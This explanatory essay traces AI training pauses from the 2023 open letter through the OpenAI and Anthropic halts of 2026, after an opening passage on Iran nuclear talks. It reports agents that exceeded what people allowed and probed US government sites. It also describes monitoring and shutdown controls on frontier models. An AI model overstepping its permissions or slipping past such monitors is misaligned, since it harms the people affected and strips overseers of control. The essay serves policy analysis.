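The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that declared the war over and began 60 days of nuclear talks, according to Axios (2026). The two countries were soon disagreeing again about how long any limits should last. Trump, who had demanded a permanent ban on enrichment, suggested that he would accept a 15-year suspension, while Iran wanted a shorter one, as the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports. A 15-year suspension starting in 2026 would end in 2041, a decade after the enrichment limit that Trump abandoned in 2018 was due to expire.

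By November they still had no final agreement, and Iran was refusing to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. American and Iranian officials agree that Iran did not resume enrichment in 2026, but this may be due more to the damage to its plants than to restraint.

Nobody outside Iran can verify its remaining stockpile. The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month but had not done so for 17 months, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while the United States threatens more attacks. The inspectors also do not know the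 exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

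## The 2023 call for a six-month AI training pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter, but no major company agreed to pause, so the episode doesn't show how an AI pause would end. The argument over the letter's terms is still useful because later proposals mostly replaced the end date with conditions for lifting the pause.

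Training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. For the biggest models, it takes thousands of specialised chips several months. The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but became widely known a week later. It asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, it called on governments to impose one. Other AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing models.

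During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up regulators, liability rules, public funding for safety research, and systems for labelling synthetic media and tracking compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models).

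The organisers admitted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They hoped the pause would get competing companies to coordinate and would channel political will. The letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, but three weeks later, on 12 April, the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described the request as a pause until the laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe.

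The letter named nobody to decide whether the pause would end after six months or when the protocols were ready. If every major company had paused and the protocols had been half finished on 22 September, one company could have resumed training because it had waited the six months, while another insisted that the pause should last until the protocols were ready.

The organisers did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, raised this objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The organisers replied that the computation used in training was a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but they did not propose one.

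Choosing a compute limit would have been awkward. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The policy brief of 12 April reproduces an outside estimate that GPT-4 took 700 percent more compute than the next closest model, Google's Minerva. If that is right, a limit set at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI at once but let Google use eight times as much compute as it had for Minerva. A company with better training methods might also have surpassed GPT-4 with less compute.

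The means of verifying a pause were also undeveloped. The brief recommends that governments monitor data centres, and that chips carry software to alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. No such system existed in 2023, so the pause would have depended largely on trusting the companies to comply.

The organisers cited the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a precedent. But the biologists' letter of 1974 named specific experiments, called for a conference and was signed by several leading researchers in the field. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did not sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May Altman did sign a one-sentence statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global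 priority (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023) but did not call for a halt to any work.

### Arguments over the risk and the length

The organisers believed that the companies would like to pause but feared losing ground to competitors, another example of the prisoner's dilemma. They thought that pressure would ease if every laboratory made a public commitment. Not everyone who signed expected the companies to stop, and some mainly wanted to alert regulators and the public.

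Some critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Its first footnote cited a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. The four researchers agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media. But in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that AI already causes harm through the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

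Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, thought the risk of losing control of AI was overstated. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun favoured regulating products but not research, and compared designing safety measures for human-level AI to designing seatbelts before cars existed. Ng accepted that biologists in 1975 were right to contain viruses that might escape and infect people, but he saw no realistic way for an AI system to escape.

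Ng also argued, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, that a pause was unworkable unless governments intervened, and that intervention would be even worse for innovation and competition. The companies' response supports the claim that a pause was unworkable without governments. Ng's other objection, that six months would make little difference, depends on when human-level AI is forecast to arrive. Six months is 1 percent of the wait if it is 50 years away and 10 percent if it is five years away.

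Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, objected that the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called a six-month moratorium better than none but refused to sign. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that long, which implies a halt of 30 years or more.

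In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would track every specialised chip sold and cap the compute allowed for training, then lower the cap as training methods improved. They would also be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, even in a country outside the agreement. This proposal answers several questions that the letter left open, including what to do about a country that refuses to join, but it risks war. It also depends on a level of international agreement that nobody in 2023 had a clear way to reach.

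### Catching up after a pause

Other critics worried that chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies could suddenly train much more powerful models when it ended. AI policy researchers call this a hardware overhang. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, and so would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/2.5) after *t* years.

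| Length of pause | Growth in computing power per dollar |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times |
| 5 years | 4 times |
| 10 years | 16 times |
| 20 years | 256 times |

By this measure, a six-month pause would add only about 15 percent, too small a jump to be dangerous. The objection is much stronger against the longer pause Yudkowsky proposed. But the calculation leaves out the extra chips that companies would buy during a pause and the better training methods they would develop on smaller models. Later proposals for ending an AI pause directly model this growth.

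Belrose thought that lifting the pause gradually would reduce the problem but not remove it, and doubted that politicians would manage a careful phase-out. Countries taking part in the pause would disagree over when to end it, and progress in other countries would set an unofficial deadline. AI safety researchers would meanwhile have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose also feared that a body powerful enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny.

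The organisers had already addressed the worry about other countries by saying that six months was too short for them to catch up. That was a reasonable answer for a six-month pause, but it did not apply to a pause lasting until the safety protocols were ready, which is how the organisers described their request twelve days later.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for such catch-up growth. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stalled progress in 1939, and the record rose very quickly from 1963, once builders could get jet engines developed for aircraft. The review found no other good example. It suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely, that a ban drives away investors and skilled workers, and that chips would improve more slowly if AI companies bought fewer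 of them.

This is fair evidence that overhang is uncommon. But if bans are seldom lifted all at once, there is also little evidence about what happens when one is, as would be the case with a fixed-term pause. The naval building holiday and the 1958 nuclear test moratorium are not close parallels for AI, but governments used both to prepare for a burst of activity afterwards.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was open to some pauses. In *We're Not Ready*, however, he guessed, with little confidence, that an American pause would do harm if it relied on executive orders that the next administration was likely to overturn, was enforced unevenly, and did not slow progress in chips and training methods. Larsen (2023), in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to build institutions that would reduce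 AI risk after the pause ended.

### What companies did by September 2023

In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's literal terms for at least part of the six months without pausing anything. It was also adding features to GPT-4, which Altman said raised safety issues the letter had left out. Khrushchev's 1958 objection to a one-year test ban applies here too, since a company that needs six months between large training runs anyway loses nothing by observing a six-month pause.

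Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and reported in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Gemini's training is the best candidate for a run that the pause would have stopped, although outsiders could not have compared the model with GPT-4 during training. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) concluded that the supposed pause was "more like a firing gun". AI companies did speed up, but there is no good evidence that the letter caused this. The success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had already given them a strong reason to move faster.

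The six months ended on 22 September. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom". But he considered it a success because it had brought worries about AI into the mainstream, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute asked governments for regulation instead of another six-month pause. It wanted them to register large concentrations of compute, require audits, and license the deployment of powerful systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, was less satisfied and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

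Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, now spoke of "slowing down" AI and had placed his hopes in a summit Britain would host in November. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the organisers had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

The organisers have a good case that the letter changed public debate, but a weaker one that it changed policy. They cited progress on the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission had already proposed in 2021. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) welcomed that law and other new rules in *The Pause Letter*, but conceded that the technology had advanced faster than regulation.

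### Pauses triggered by tests

Around the time the six months ran out, researchers and companies were working on pauses that would start when a model proved dangerous. In September 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed "coordinated pausing". Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. The developers would resume work only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

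Suppose one company finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. It stops developing the model and warns its competitors, which stop work on models likely to have the same ability. The companies resume when they have found adequate safeguards, which might take a week or two years. Nobody has to guess the length of the pause in advance or decide whether the model is "more powerful than GPT-4".

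Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange this. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, let one auditor test all their models, or follow a legal requirement. They warned that an agreement among competitors to stop work might break competition law. A company also has little reason to search hard for a result that would halt its own work, so the shared auditor and the legal requirement are more convincing than a voluntary pause.

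Companies adopted parts of the idea. On 19 September 2023, three days before the six months ended, Anthropic published a policy that tied each level of model capability to required safety and security measures. The company promised to test for the next level each time the effective compute used in training grew fourfold, and to pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that barred further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

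These policies had clearer conditions for lifting a pause than the 2023 letter, but each company wrote its own thresholds, largely judged its own tests and could revise the rules. One company's refusal to adopt safeguards could also weaken the others' policies. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies eventually paused some of their work in 2026.

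Aguirre objected that even careful companies planned to experiment until their systems were "manifestly dangerous" and only then consider a pause. By the time a model fails a test, it already exists, and someone could steal it. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, also considered voluntary commitments insufficient. They proposed a worldwide cap on the compute used to train a model. They also wanted developers to show that risks were acceptably low before critical experiments could go ahead, whereas company policies let work continue until a test reveals a problem.

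### The superintelligence statement of 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement that specified no time period. Its first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement has since received more than 134,000 signatures, according to the institute's website.

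The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the organisers define as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that superintelligence would be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the launch announcement, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions are partly right, since the halt would continue by default but could end if both conditions were met.

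The 2025 statement is unusual in making public consent a separate requirement from the start. This avoids a problem that arose with Swiss gene-modified crops and commercial whaling, where scientific findings could not settle the public's other objections. However, the statement does not specify how to measure consent. The institute's own poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, and that only 5 percent supported unregulated development. Tegmark claimed that 95 percent did not want a race to superintelligence, but that figure apparently counts everyone outside the 5 percent, including people who were unsure.

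The scientific condition is harder to meet. Researchers disagreed about the danger in 2025, as they had in 2023, and the statement named no body to decide when they had reached a consensus. They also cannot test a superintelligent system without building one, so their evidence would have to come from weaker systems that might behave differently. The boundary of the prohibition is just as uncertain, because a company could keep training more capable models for years while maintaining that none was superintelligent.

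## The AI company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, paused parts of their work several times in 2026. Each company acted alone, set its own terms and decided for itself when to resume, whereas the pause proposed in the 2023 letter depended on an agreement among competitors. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which AI agents went beyond what people had asked or allowed them to do.

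The halts covered different stages of the work. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Inference means running an existing model.

| Halt | Dates | End term |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Unclear |
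| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August | More evidence of safe behaviour |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | At least six weeks, and satisfactory progress |
| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | From the end of the model's training | 14 days |

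### When OpenAI's first pause began

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI defines a model's cyber capabilities as critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company's safety framework required it to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

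Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models meant for release. News reports disagreed about the timing. Heath's TIME article, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), treated the pause as still under way, while Constellation Research's headline, *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, put it in the future.

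OpenAI gave no exact start date for the two-week pause, but it describes the pause in the past tense and contrasts it with the largest planned run, which "remains on hold". The pause was therefore over by 18 August and must have begun by 4 August. That was before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August, though staff may already have seen early test results.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, partly to test whether the largest run would be safe to start. OpenAI had separately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time. Many workloads involving Astra were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first.

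By then OpenAI had begun isolating risky work more strictly from the internet and from the company's other networks, and had expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a halt. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers.

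OpenAI did not say whether it had planned on two weeks from the start or resumed when the work was done. It had launched Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after it announced the slowdown. The hold on the largest run had a condition for lifting it but no end date, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had enough evidence to proceed. The company said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, but in August outsiders had little information beyond its own account.

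### Anthropic changes its position

When OpenAI announced its August measures, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed a several-week halt of its own.

On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took its title from a July open letter by AI company employees about "pacing the frontier". Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly as some had that summer could do enormous damage.

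Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could act on their own and deceive people, so researchers could use extra time to study behaviour that mattered. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

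This is a good answer to critics who asked in 2023 what a pause would be for. It also suggests a reason to pause late rather than early, since the most useful research requires models close to the dangerous ones. But a company that waits for those models has less time left when it stops, and by Amodei's account progress was already speeding up.

### OpenAI stops again in September

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it recorded in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, also gives 20 September as the start and adds that the halt covered inference with tools. An Associated Press report carried in AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places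 the decision within hours of a company disclosure on 25 September, but that was when the public learned of the pause. For about the first five of its eleven days, nobody outside the company could have asked whether OpenAI was keeping to it.

The September pause was broader than the one in August because it stopped evaluation as well as training. Stopping evaluation has a drawback for safety, since a company that cannot run its strongest models cannot test them. It makes sense if the company no longer trusts the test environment itself.

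OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Outsiders could not tell from that statement whether the condition had been met. The biologists of 1974 were almost as vague when they asked for "some resolution" of the open questions, but they at least put the decision to a conference of 155 people, while OpenAI decided internally.

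OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* three days before it resumed training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants commonly rely on them. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. However, it called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework for them when training restarted.

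OpenAI's safeguards were more definite by mid-November. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, notes that OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, counted from when someone gives the order to stop. This is much faster than the August procedure. A model must also pass a review before staff can use it outside research, and another before release.

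The September pause therefore gave way to standing controls. But the company can rewrite these controls because they are its own rules, whereas the recombinant DNA pause led to guidelines that a government funder could enforce. OpenAI also said that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, which may be more realistic than expecting a single halt to last until AI is safe.

### Anthropic's delay until January

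Anthropic's most recent halt, which Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

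Anthropic kept its existing models on sale and continued smaller-scale research. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects. Separately, it held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

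Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). January is therefore the earliest the delay can end. This condition avoids the main weakness of a fixed term, which is that work can resume with the problem unsolved. But Anthropic itself decides whether an extension is necessary, and it loses money if it extends the delay. As of early December, nobody could know whether Anthropic would start pretraining in January or wait longer.

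A company can prepare data, code and chips for a training run while it delays the run, as Japan designed the *Yamato* before the naval limits expired. If Anthropic does this, the delay will set it back by less than six weeks. Moving more than 100 people to other work is probably better evidence of restraint than the January date, because some of them would otherwise have been doing that preparation.

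Amodei does not call any of this a pause. He prefers "pacing", which he defined in September as taking adequate time to make models safe without halting training or technical progress. In the same essay he describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. However, the delay does halt pretraining for one model at one company, and pausing and pacing differ mostly in scale.

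### Fourteen days before a model can help build the next

Amodei also announced a recurring waiting period. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If each model helps build the next as soon as it exists, the cycle could speed up until people no longer understand or control it. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

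He wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. This is part of the fourth of his five proposed principles for frontier AI legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, external evaluators inside the companies, and control over the general pace of development. Anthropic describes its own 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. BNN Bloomberg sees the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

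Unlike the January delay, the wait ends on day 14 whatever the company has learned about the model, with no safety finding required. The rule is also open to interpretation because Anthropic decides when training is finished and whether a model "advances the frontier". The 2023 letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was similarly unclear. If the company would have spent two weeks testing a new model anyway, the rule changes little, much as a one-year test ban would have made little difference to Khrushchev.

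A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 25 percent faster than the old one. In 60 days with the old model, researchers complete what would have taken 48 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 12 days. A 14-day wait sets them back just under three days.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much the combined effect of a waiting period over many generations of AI models would delay superintelligence. It uses a model of accelerating AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters.

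| Waiting period for each new model | Estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's practice) | 37 days |
| 60 days (the minimum Amodei wants in law) | 126 days |

The longer wait would gain about four months. Gould and Bostock point out that this is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. A forecasting model of something that has never happened deserves limited trust, but their explanation is persuasive because a company's previous AI model is usually only slightly worse than its newest.

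### Whether the slowdown is long enough

Gould and Bostock's estimates do not cover Anthropic's training delay, which happens once, at one company, and affects only pretraining. It will probably postpone dangerous capabilities for less time than the delay itself lasts. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods on smaller models, which would make the delayed run more productive, and OpenAI and other competitors do not have to stop.

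If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day as they would have without it. Under the 1963 safeguards on American nuclear testing, the government similarly strengthened its monitoring and laboratories instead of relying on the length of the halt.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing the disadvantage to Anthropic, which may be large even if the delay hardly slows the field.

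The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic's models would take six more generations to reach the most dangerous levels once self-improvement takes off. On the generous assumption that each day of waiting delays progress by a full day, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days, and six 90-day waits by almost a year and a half.

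### Were the pauses good for business?

Several critics think the companies' caution suits their commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted after the September essay that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not think the industry should regulate itself. A company has an interest in rules that slow everyone down while it is ahead.

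OpenAI had a different commercial problem. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra was straining the company's computing capacity, and that in September it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision to pause, but the lost training time may have hurt the company's business less than it seems.

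OpenAI maintains that its pause of training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's six-week delay does not seem to have frightened investors. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November at $83, rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however, and shareholders may have liked the rest of the news.

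In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a more fundamental objection to Amodei's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them is worth the acceleration.

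The commercial argument explains the length of these halts better than it explains why they happened. A company that cannot contain its models has its own reasons to stop, since it would bear much of the blame and liability for the damage. In the repeated game, a short pause to fix such a problem may benefit the company even if nobody else pauses. This makes brief pauses easy to explain, but it gives much less reason to expect a company to hold back for a year when its own systems seem secure and the danger falls mainly on other people.

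### What evaluators inside a company could verify

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in letting outsiders check its promises. In September it committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and it has since begun working with them. The evaluators are to have access like that of employees so that they can verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing.

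Evaluators with that access could probably tell whether Anthropic had started pretraining before January, since a frontier run occupies many chips for a long time. The 14-day wait would be harder to check. The rule bans research meant to improve capabilities but not research on safety, and the same experiment can serve both purposes. Inspectors in Antarctica have a similar problem with seismic surveys, which could be either science or prospecting. Evaluators would need records of what employees did with the new model, and would have to judge why they did it.

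Bank supervisors also have the backing of a regulator that can impose penalties. Anthropic's evaluators depend on the company's voluntary commitment, so they may be able to reveal that it broke a promise but cannot stop it from doing so. This is one reason Amodei wants the arrangement written into law.

### Competitors and the White House

Both companies say it would be easier to slow down if others did too. At a staff meeting in early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He cautioned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, a problem Alaga and Schuett had raised in 2023.

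OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities (ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. To give companies a common measure of progress, OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' skill at predicting text has changed over time. But the proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to work towards industry standards with or without government support, and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

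The American government has offered limited help. President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI development, although Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The accord may make companies' promises easier to check, but it does not require competitors to stop when one company does.

A company that pauses alone lets others catch up, so the size of its lead limits how long it can pause. Amodei puts the gap between American frontier companies at a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week pause fits within those margins, but the extra year or two he hopes for does not.

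## Proposals for ending an internationally agreed AI pause

Governments that paused together could maintain the pause for longer than a company acting alone, but rivals who distrust each other would first have to agree on how it ends. No such agreement exists, and most proposals for one have concentrated on the restrictions, though three cover in more detail how the pause would end.

### Three designs

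Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries agree to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new international organisation would draft conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accepted them, the cap would rise in steps as the conditions were met. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

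An extension also needs agreement, so the cap would presumably lapse if the parties deadlocked. A government that wanted to resume could therefore reject every set of conditions and wait for the cap to lapse. Two objectors had similar power over the WTO's customs moratorium in March 2026.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of unlimited duration, led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer.

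The proposal leaves the exact conditions for lifting the pause open but suggests several. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Amendments need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could keep the restrictions in place.

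The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a detailed scenario rather than a treaty text. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, and the announcement of its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

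2040 is more a target than an expiry date. The pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. The team behind the plan estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

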